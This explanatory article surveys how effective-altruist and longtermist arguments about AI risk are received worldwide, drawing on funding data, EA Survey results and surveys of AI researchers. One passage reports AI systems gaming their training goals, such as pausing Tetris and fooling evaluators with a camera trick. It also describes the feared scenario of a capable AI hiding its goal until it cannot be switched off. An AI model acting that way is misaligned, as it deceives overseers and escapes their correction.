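# How researchers in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America have received effective-altruist and longtermist arguments about AI risk

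## What is the effective-altruist case about AI risk, and which parts can be accepted separately?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how a given amount of money or work can do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. It grew up around 2010, largely in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill were asking people to pledge a share of their income to charity (through Giving What We Can) and to choose careers by how much good they could do in them (through 80,000 Hours). In 2011 the two projects decided to form an umbrella organisation and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism. The moral idea is older, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that our duty to save a child does not weaken because the child lives ten thousand miles away. Singer is a utilitarian, which means he believes the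 right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. The movement draws heavily on utilitarianism but doesn't require anyone to accept it, and MacAskill has defined effective altruism in a way that leaves room for other moral duties.

Effective altruists' interest in AI came partly from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord worked there, and the institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Around 2017 Ord and MacAskill coined the word longtermism for the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism is the further view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions today.

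Meanwhile, the rationalist community in California was coming to similar worries in a different way. This network, centered on the website LessWrong, studies reasoning and was among the first to argue that advanced AI could end humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky launched the site in 2009, nine years after founding what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Many people belonged to both the rationalist and effective-altruist communities.

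### Money and recruits

The largest funder of early AI safety work was Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Now called Coefficient Giving, it dates its first AI safety grants to 2015 and says it "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025). *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's grants and organisations up to June 2026, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $43.2 million in 2017 and $81.7 million in 2021. A $30 million grant to OpenAI made up most of the 2017 figure. Some of the money went to university computer scientists, including $5.6 million over two years to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried backed effective altruism, gave at least $18.7 million for AI safety in half a year before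 it collapsed in November 2022.

People joined the AI safety community through student groups, web forums and career advice. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined but typical computer science student at an American university who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and ends up building language models at a tech company. The paper argues that several overlapping circles have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk supplied its founding ideas.

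Funding has since grown substantially. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion likely in 2026. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this is hard to reconcile with those figures. It counts about $335 million in itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, whereas Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million in 2024 and 2025.

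### The argument and its arithmetic

The longtermist case for working on AI runs like this:

1. People count equally, whenever they live.
2. There may be very many people in the future.
3. Extinction would prevent all those lives, which is a loss on top of the deaths of everyone alive at the time.
4. Advanced AI could cause extinction.
5. So even a small reduction in that risk is worth a great deal.

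The last step relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom gave the best-known version of the calculation in 2013. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there will be 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change far too small for anyone to detect, would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation.

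The fullest philosophical defence is Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), which notes that humanity has about 5,000 years of recorded history behind it and perhaps a billion years ahead. Thornley's digest of the paper, *Summary*, sets out the numbers. Even a 0.1% chance of lasting that billion years, at ten billion lives per century, gives an expected 10¹⁴ future people. Greaves and MacAskill think the true figure is at least 10²⁴, because humanity might settle space or create digital minds. Spending $250 billion on health systems to prevent pandemics would cut extinction risk by about 1 in 2.2 million. On the 10²⁴ figure, that saves around 200 million expected lives per $100, compared with about 0.025 for the best charities helping people today.

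The result depends heavily on the population figure. With a figure of 10¹⁴, the same calculation has pandemic spending saving about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the charities. The huge margin in favour of pandemic spending comes from larger figures that include space settlement and digital minds, which are the most speculative part of the estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill give AI a special role in their paper. Some people hold that we should make lives good but have no reason to bring good lives into being, so they don't see the lives that extinction prevents as a great loss. Greaves and MacAskill reply that superintelligent AI could shape the future for a very long time whether or not anyone dies, so guiding its development could also prevent many bad lives. To get from what is best to what we ought to do, they argue that if an action has far better effects than the alternatives,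 requires little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral constraint, we should take it, or another just as good. They think giving money to guide AI meets these conditions.

Effective altruists came to AI partly through this argument and partly through cause prioritisation, which means ranking problems by how much good extra money or work on them would do. The usual criteria are scale (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress more money would buy). Coefficient Giving, which calls scale "importance", gives lead poisoning as an example. Lead poisoning causes around a million deaths a year, drew only $10–15 million a year in philanthropy before 2024, and responds to cheap measures. Blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted on contaminated turmeric.

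In 2015, AI risk looked very large in scale to anyone who accepted the argument above, and it was neglected, since almost nobody was funding safety work. Estimates of its tractability were closer to guesses. Coefficient Giving accepts that formal cost-effectiveness calculations are less helpful when a goal is as hard to measure as reducing the probability of catastrophe, and that its staff rely on qualitative judgment in such cases. The argument from neglectedness has since weakened, because one funder now expects to commit over $1 billion in a year.

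### Five things that come apart

The effective-altruist case about AI risk has at least five parts: a factual claim that AI could be catastrophic, a commitment to doing good impartially, the weight given to the far future, a willingness to act on tiny probabilities, and the movement itself. People who first encounter the case, for example at a student group or in a job interview, can easily take these parts as a single package.

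The factual claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe can be accepted or disputed without taking a position on ethics. Developers train an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards higher scores, and it is hard to write down what we want as a score. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, lists some early cases where systems did something unintended. One paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another used a camera trick to make human evaluators believe that a robot hand was completing its task. The fear is that a far more capable system with an unintended goal would have reason to hide it, and to behave well until people could no longer switch it off. In 2020 Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, by multiplying two personal judgments, a 50% chance of human-level AI and a 20% chance of catastrophe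 if it arrives.

Impartial beneficence, one part of utilitarian thinking, is the view that we should help strangers as much as people close to us. A father can worry about AI because of his own daughters without holding this view.

The weight given to the far future can also be accepted or rejected separately. A person can be impartial among everyone now alive and still think that people who never come to exist have lost nothing. Someone can also accept duties to future generations without accepting impartiality. Ord grounds these duties partly in what earlier generations did for us, an idea that might appeal to a traditionalist who rejects utilitarianism.

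Another dispute is about whether to act on tiny probabilities. Thornley illustrates it with a choice between spending $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance that work on AI prevents a catastrophe and spending it on help that is nearly certain to reach many people now. Some philosophers call the first choice fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections to their view, but answer that refusing such bets also has strange consequences and that the real probabilities may not be so small. Anyone who accepts Ord's 10% estimate does not need to settle this dispute, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

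Many people take AI risk seriously but reject the effective-altruist movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants humanists to lead instead. The Trump administration criticises the movement from the opposite side, complaining that it promotes AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Some insiders are also dropping the name. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whom many consider a key early figure, now denies any link. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who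 now call themselves simply people working on AI safety. This is only one writer's impression, but it suggests that the work can survive without the label.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley try to work out how much the factual claim supports by itself, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They take Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

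Next they consider a package of precautions against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and suppose that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, or about $517 billion if one counts only Americans already alive. Both figures exceed the package's cost, even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. The argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, and one can accept it without joining a movement.

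AI accounts for perhaps $10 billion of the cost. On the same assumptions, that spending breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the precautions would avert a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They call that a low bar, and perhaps it is, but they do not derive the figure from anything. The calculation also depends on the danger being near. If the benefit arrived in 75 years instead of ten, the 7% discount rate would shrink $1.27 trillion to about $8 billion, and most of today's adults would be dead. The $7 million figure reflects what Americans will pay for safety. A poorer country would normally use a lower one, so its government might find the same precautions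 too expensive to fund alone, though Shulman and Thornley note that states could share the cost.

They see this as an advantage over the longtermist argument, which they think would justify too much sacrifice. A government that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations would have reason to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office.

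However, leaving out the far future changes how much caution one can justify. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only people who already exist. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to one third. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. In 2003, when he counted all possible future people, he argued that even very long delays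 could be worthwhile.

The model's conclusion depends on the medicine arriving. In a forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse the stance behind the model. Still, it shows that two people can agree on the danger and disagree about a pause because only one of them counts people not yet born.

### "Continental" in two senses

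Continental philosophy has a reputation for disliking this kind of arithmetic, but that is not a reason to expect the same of people in continental Europe, meaning the mainland and Scandinavia. Continental philosophy is a tradition that runs from Hegel through Nietzsche and Heidegger to Foucault and Derrida, and English-speaking philosophers use the label mainly to distinguish it from their own "analytic" style. American universities teach it, while many philosophers in Germany and Scandinavia work in the analytic style. Bostrom, who multiplied out the 10¹⁶ lives, comes from Sweden. Some readers on the mainland may be unfamiliar with effective altruism. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, introduces it to a French audience as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

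## Who belongs to effective altruism outside the US and UK, and what do they prioritise?

Most of what we know about the movement's members comes from a voluntary online questionnaire that started in 2014 and is now run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The forum's index page, *Effective Altruism Survey*, calls it annual, but it has run every two years since 2020. The latest edition, which closed around the end of 2024, had 2,078 respondents. Moss, who leads the survey team, lists no newer edition among his publications as of mid-2026, and none had appeared by December. The answers therefore predate the Trump administration's attacks on the movement in September 2026, which Forlini describes.

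The respondents are members and sympathisers, and few are likely to be AI researchers. Only 18.5% named research, on any subject, as their main career strategy for having an impact.

### Where they live

*EA Survey 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) reports where respondents live. The head counts below are its percentages multiplied by 2,078, so they are approximate.

| Residence | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
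| United States | 34.4% | 715 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 280 |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 665 |
| – of which Germany | 7.0% | 145 |
| – of which the Netherlands | 5.8% | 120 |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 415 |
| – of which Canada | 4.8% | 100 |
| – of which Australia | 3.9% | 80 |

Slightly more than half of the respondents live outside the two countries where the movement began. But the label "rest of the world" is misleading, since Canada and Australia make up almost nine of its twenty percentage points. Elsey and Moss told a reader that about 7% of the sample live in low- and middle-income countries, around half of them in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. That comes to roughly 145 people, about as many as in Germany alone, with an average of about 18 in each of the four named countries. South East Asia, Africa and the Middle East have few respondents or none.

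Estonia has about 1.4 million inhabitants but 1.9% of the respondents, or around 40 people, which is more than half the total for four countries with over three billion inhabitants combined. This might reflect greater interest among Estonians, or it might reflect the efforts of whoever runs the Estonian group. Elsey and Moss warn that in a small country an energetic organiser can get nearly every member to answer. They also distrust per-capita rankings, because some countries go from the top ten in one year to no respondents in the next.

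Most of these figures count people by where they live, which also hides migration. An Indian computer scientist who found the movement's ideas persuasive and took a job in California would count as an American. In the 2022 survey, 1.8% of respondents came from India, but less than half that number lived there, and the largest group of emigrants had gone to the United States. In 2024, 34% of respondents living in the UK and 62% of those living in Switzerland came from another country.

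The American and British share of respondents fell for several years, but the decline seems to have stopped or slowed since 2022, when 35% were from the US and 14% from the UK. The survey has also shrunk, from around 3,000 people rating the causes in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024.

Members in mainland Europe are more likely than American members to be students (28.2% against 15.5%) and are slightly more satisfied with the community (7.4 out of 10 against 6.9). Length of membership probably explains part of the gap in satisfaction, since people who joined earlier are less satisfied, and Americans and Britons have on average been members for longer.

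### Comparing countries by cause

Respondents rated each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). In 2024, AI risk and global health tied for the highest ratings. About 70% of respondents gave each a 4 or a 5, and 35% rated AI risk the top priority, compared with 30% for global health.

To compare countries, Elsey and Moss calculate a single score for each person. They average the ratings for AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and existential risk into a "longtermist" score, average those for global health and mental health into a "neartermist" score, and subtract the second from the first. Suppose someone gives the first four causes 5, 4, 3 and 4, global health 4 and mental health 2. The two averages are 4 and 3, so the person scores +1, but without the mental health rating the score would be zero. Mental health is rated low nearly everywhere, so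 a positive national average doesn't show that a country's members prefer longtermist causes. The scores are useful mainly for comparing countries with each other.

Those differences are small. British respondents scored about 0.18 higher than Americans, and the standard deviation within each country is around 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Briton would outscore a randomly chosen American about 55% of the time. The British also scored significantly higher than the Dutch. In 2022 the countries leaning furthest towards the longtermist causes were the Czech Republic and Sweden. Both samples were small, but nothing here suggests that members in mainland Europe as a group avoid these causes.

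Even the British lead may reflect how engaged respondents are with the movement more than their country. Engagement was the survey's strongest predictor of which causes respondents prioritised, and about 41% of British respondents placed themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 24% of Americans and 28% of other Europeans. In Oxford the figure was 72%.

### Why country dropped out of the analysis

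Rethink Priorities also ran regressions on the 2024 ratings to estimate how much each characteristic mattered with the others held constant. In the first version, which included whether a respondent lived in the United States, living elsewhere appeared to change how people rated AI risk, climate change, mental health and existential risks other than AI. Taken alone, this result could suggest that Americans see these matters differently from everyone else.

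The analysts then tried a more flexible model, a random forest, which could predict a separate rating for each country instead of grouping all non-American countries together. Predictions varied a lot between countries, but the United States was close to most of the others on every cause. A few outlying countries, such as the Philippines and India, had probably produced the apparent American difference. The analysts decided that comparing Americans with "everyone else" was misleading and removed country from the published models.

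This is decent evidence that "outside the US" is not a useful category, at least among members, but country may still make a difference. Filipino and Indian members may well have different priorities, perhaps because their local groups chose different causes, but there are too few of them to tell, and most African countries have no usable average. With 18 respondents and a standard deviation of 1, a national average has a margin of error of about plus or minus half a point, well over twice the gap between Britain and the United States. A dozen friends from one active group could shift that average.

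The 2022 data give a similar picture. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss (2024) found that US residents were slightly less supportive of the longtermist causes, and that living in the US had only a few small associations with agreement with the underlying ideas. That analysis used the same crude split between US residents and everyone else, so the same caution applies.

### Members disagree about longtermism itself

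People can rate AI risk highly without being longtermists, so since 2022 the survey has also asked directly whether they agree that, in trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the very distant future. This claim is close to strong longtermism. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. In 2024 the average answer was neutral, only about a tenth of a point lower on the five-point scale than in 2022. The neutral average is a bit misleading, because "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" are each more common than the middle answer.

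Some of the assumptions behind longtermist calculations have less support. Greaves and MacAskill's largest population figures rely partly on digital minds, but in 2022 only 27% of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other nonbiological minds, while 43% disagreed. Two thirds said they were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact, but slightly more opposed than supported being roughly risk-neutral, even if that meant probably achieving nothing.

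In 2022, the correlation between agreement with the longtermist statement and the combined cause score was 0.46, so each accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other. That is fairly strong for a single survey question, but comfort with low odds of success predicted people's causes about equally well. Discussing the 2022 results, Moss suggested that the two camps differ more over what they count as good evidence than over how much the future matters.

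Members' interest in AI still appears to be connected to the philosophy. In 2024, people who agreed more with the longtermist statement tended to rate AI risk higher. When asked to divide up the movement's resources, people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as large a share to "longtermist" work. The second finding is weaker than it looks, because the option on the form read "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone who expects an AI catastrophe in ten years and has no opinion about the year 3000 could reasonably have chosen to fund it.

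On the same question, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. People may become more longtermist as they spend time in the movement, or those who don't may leave. The measure of engagement may also skew the result. One reader of the 2022 report pointed out that it favours people who work directly on the movement's causes over those who donate from an ordinary job. Moss replied that the pattern also appears among people who have pledged part of their income to charity. Money and jobs could also contribute to the pattern, but testing this would require evidence from outside the survey.

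*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* disagrees with Rethink Priorities' results. It covers people who work more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes, and it concludes that effective altruists are lukewarm about longtermism, though one might have expected such an active group to be keen on it. It attributes the disagreement to the different samples. Without a list of who belongs to the movement, it is hard to say which sample is better.

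### The people who don't answer

The EA Survey's most serious limitation is who responds to it. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers, 2024) invited anyone who "broadly" identifies with effective altruism or is at all engaged with the community. In the comments, a group organiser asked when the survey would close so they could plan how to get members to take part. Someone at a university in São Paulo who found the argument about future generations repellent and never came back had no reason to respond, and probably never saw the invitation.

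Suppose 1,000 computer science students in each of two countries hear the longtermist argument, and 100 join the movement in the first country but only 10 in the second. If the people who join are similar in both places, a survey of members will find the same average opinions in each country, even though the argument was ten times as attractive in the first. Only the number of respondents would differ. But that number also depends on how many people heard the argument, whether they could read it in their own language (most of the movement's writing is in English), and how heavily the survey was promoted. There may be only 145 respondents from LMICs because the ideas put people off there, or because hardly anyone has come across them.

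Weighting the responses can't fix this. Pollsters usually weight a lopsided sample to match a census or voting records, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that effective altruism has few or no such benchmarks. It adds that response rates are low and probably differ between groups, and that parts of the movement may not see the survey advertised. Sampling the general public would hardly help either. In a survey of 6,000 Americans, only about 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and at most three seemed to have any real involvement in it. Those numbers would presumably be even lower in most other countries.

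Following the same people over time helps only a little, because about three quarters of the respondents identifiable in 2022 did not reappear in 2024. Some had presumably left the movement, while others may have ignored the email or used a different address. Among those who answered in 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were more satisfied with the community, but not much more likely than others to expect to be in it three years later. This is mild evidence against the idea that the movement is steadily losing everyone who isn't worried about AI, though it comes only from people who had stayed.

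The survey also misses people who work on AI risk but have had little to do with effective altruism. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that AI safety now has its own ways of recruiting people, and that many join because they care about AI, not because of the movement. Olvera, who was a diplomat in West Africa when she first got involved in 2017, is describing her own circles and gives no figures. If she is right, a researcher in Warsaw or Nairobi could work on AI safety for years and have no reason to take the survey.

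## Do AI researchers in Europe and Asia rate extreme risk differently from those in North America?

Surveys of AI researchers reach people who would never fill in the EA Survey, including some who dislike effective altruism. The largest survey to compare views of extreme risk by region suggests that Europeans and North Americans give similar answers, and that researchers educated in Asia are, if anything, slightly more worried.

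In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed a survey to everyone it could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each of them $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% for people who had graduated in Asia, 5% for Europe and 5% for North America.

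The regions are based on where people studied, which may not be where they live, so a Tsinghua graduate working at Google in California counts under Asia. "Europe" presumably includes Britain, so its figure doesn't isolate the mainland, and "Asia" combines China, India and Japan. There is no separate figure for Africa or Latin America.

### How big is the difference?

A median of 10% sounds like twice as much worry as a median of 5%, but the gap between the groups may be much smaller. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

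- The first version was about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment. In the full sample, 47% of people answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%.
- The second was about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Here 51% answered 10% or more, and the median was 10%.
- The third was like the first but limited to the next 100 years. It had a median of 5%, with 41% answering 10% or more.

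People tend to answer in round numbers, so a shift of four percentage points in the share giving high answers was enough to double the median. It's hard to tell whether the difference between Asia and the other regions is equally small, because Grace and colleagues' original appendix gives the regional medians without sample sizes or margins of error.

The second version also describes only one way the first could come true, so it should have received a lower probability. It received a higher one, which suggests that people were not calculating very carefully. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower after seeing examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and might be less easily swayed, but it would still be a mistake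 to treat 5% as a measurement.

All respondents also answered a broader question. They assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% between five possible long-run results for humanity. These are the medians:

| First degree from | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
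| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

The form gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" result, and the regional difference disappears on this question. Researchers educated in Asia were also more hopeful than the others, possibly because they expect more from the technology in general. They thought machines would reach this level 11 years sooner than everyone else did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that Asian graduates had also expected it significantly sooner than North American graduates in 2016 and 2022. That pattern has appeared in three surveys, so it is better established than the difference over extinction.

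### Objections to the questions

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions encourage "baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism or saying what the imagined AI can do and when it would arrive. He also thinks such vague ideas are dangerous because they distract from more urgent problems that AI is already causing.

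Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't address van Erven's complaint about vagueness. In *FAQ* (2025), a longer response to critics, Grace accepts part of that complaint, writing that it isn't clear what kinds of disaster respondents had in mind and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of their estimates. Vagueness is a bigger problem for the absolute numbers than for the regional comparison, since respondents from every region saw the same wording.

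An American computer scientist reacted much as van Erven did, so the reaction can't be treated as typically European. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought they were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and he disliked having to assume that human-level AI would ever exist.

Some researchers also suspect that effective altruism influenced the survey's questions. Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, and AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Grace answers that she has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. But it may be easy to find because those funders care about existential risk.

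A more serious possible bias is that people who fear AI were more willing to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given it little or no thought, the median risk estimate was still 5%. Grace found that people educated in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher. If those who did respond are typical of Asian graduates, the survey slightly understates concern among researchers as a whole.

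A little evidence suggests that some researchers decline to take AI Impacts' survey on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Of the tens of thousands, twelve replied, and two of them said they feared consequences of such research, including long-term risks taking attention from "systemic problems". Two people are far too few to show a regional pattern.

Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from that 2024 survey, the fourth round, were coming soon, but AI Impacts had listed none on its blog by January 2026. The latest published answers therefore date from October 2023, and researchers' opinions can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which they saw a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047.

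### Few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving little room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they wrote to almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed questionnaires from 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered this question in their own words.

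Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control. More answers mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3% figure for existential risk might have been higher if the coders had used different categories. Ananya Karanam, who read and sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the sorting involved subjective judgment and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Separate categories covered superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk and alignment gives 12%. That is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories,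 and some of these answers had little to do with catastrophe.

The results of the two surveys can both be true because their questions measure different things. A researcher in Munich could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already affecting elections. Another might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills nearly everyone, which the London team would probably have classified as malicious use.

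Both patterns also appear within the AI Impacts survey. Its respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% considered false information a substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with wrongly set goals came seventh. About 54% of respondents called the technical problem behind this scenario very important or among the most important in the field, but they generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

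This combination is puzzling in terms of expected value. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, without counting future generations, so extinction would outweigh almost every other worry. Perhaps researchers don't rank their worries that way or don't much trust their own numbers. Some may also think the danger is real but too distant for anyone to do much about now. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

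The London survey also has problems with who answered. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace gives 4%, which is roughly the rate counting only the answers the team used. The team offered no payment and published the questionnaire only in English.

### Would a breakdown by country help?

Respondents to the London survey worked in 92 countries, with 29% in the European Union, a quarter in the United States, 11% in the UK and 8% in China. About 17%, or 714 people, worked in low- and middle-income countries. China and India accounted for 60% of those, so fewer than 300 people worked in the other 45 low- and middle-income countries.

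O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, type of employer and several attitudes, but not by country. They did check whether researchers in the UK differed markedly from the rest on any major issue, and found no substantial differences. They deposited the full questions and a commentary on the responses in Zenodo, a public archive. Since 3,765 people gave their country of work, the team's own records should allow a breakdown by country.

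A breakdown by country would be of limited use. China's 8% of the sample is about 300 people. If they resembled the whole sample, around ten of them (3.4%) would have named existential risk, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The American figure would rest on about 32 answers. A Chinese share half or twice as large as the American one could easily be due to chance, and in most African countries there would be nobody to count. Grouping countries into regions would help, as would combining existential risk with alignment.

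The comparisons that the team did publish suggest that respondents' worries depend partly on their beliefs about the technology. About half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, which the questionnaire left undefined, was inevitable. Around 5% of those who thought so worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 10% of those who disagreed and 2% of those who thought it inevitable. If researchers in two countries had different worries, they might simply have different expectations of what AI will be able to do.

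### Students in Beijing

A survey of Chinese students seems to point in the opposite direction from the AI Impacts result for Asia. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) polled 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China, through online platforms open only to current students. About 17% agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence and 64% disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

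Most of these students are not AI researchers, and many may never have taken a course in the subject. They were also asked whether they agreed with a statement that AI is a threat, not how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might reasonably agree or disagree with that statement, depending on how they read it. So the students' answers don't contradict the 10% median among published researchers from across Asia.

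When Corvino and Li asked Chinese students which risks from AI concerned them most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy, so their results don't show that the students dismiss the danger. Half expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, but 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it and 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large systems.

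Corvino and Li conclude that these students are less worried about existential threats than people in Europe and the United States. Their evidence is thin, since it consists mainly of polls of American adults, and some of those polls were a year older and worded differently. In one of those polls, 44% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause extinction. In another, by Rethink Priorities, Americans also put AI last among the causes of extinction. Support for regulation was about as high in an American poll (82%) as among the students.

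The students may also not have answered every question freely. They were anonymous, but had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid 3 to 20 yuan. Corvino and Li note that strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States matches the government's own position. A student might be more careful in answering questions about those policies than in answering whether a machine could outthink a human.

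### Scepticism about an intelligence explosion

Part of the case for extreme risk is the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design successively better AI systems until people are no longer needed in the process. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this idea in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

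A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care more about applications and making money. Participants also described scepticism in Germany and the UK, which a doctoral student contrasted with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley. Field and colleagues rightly call these international comparisons speculative. Much of the evidence is second-hand, and the professor personally seems to have taken the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, predicting that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means".

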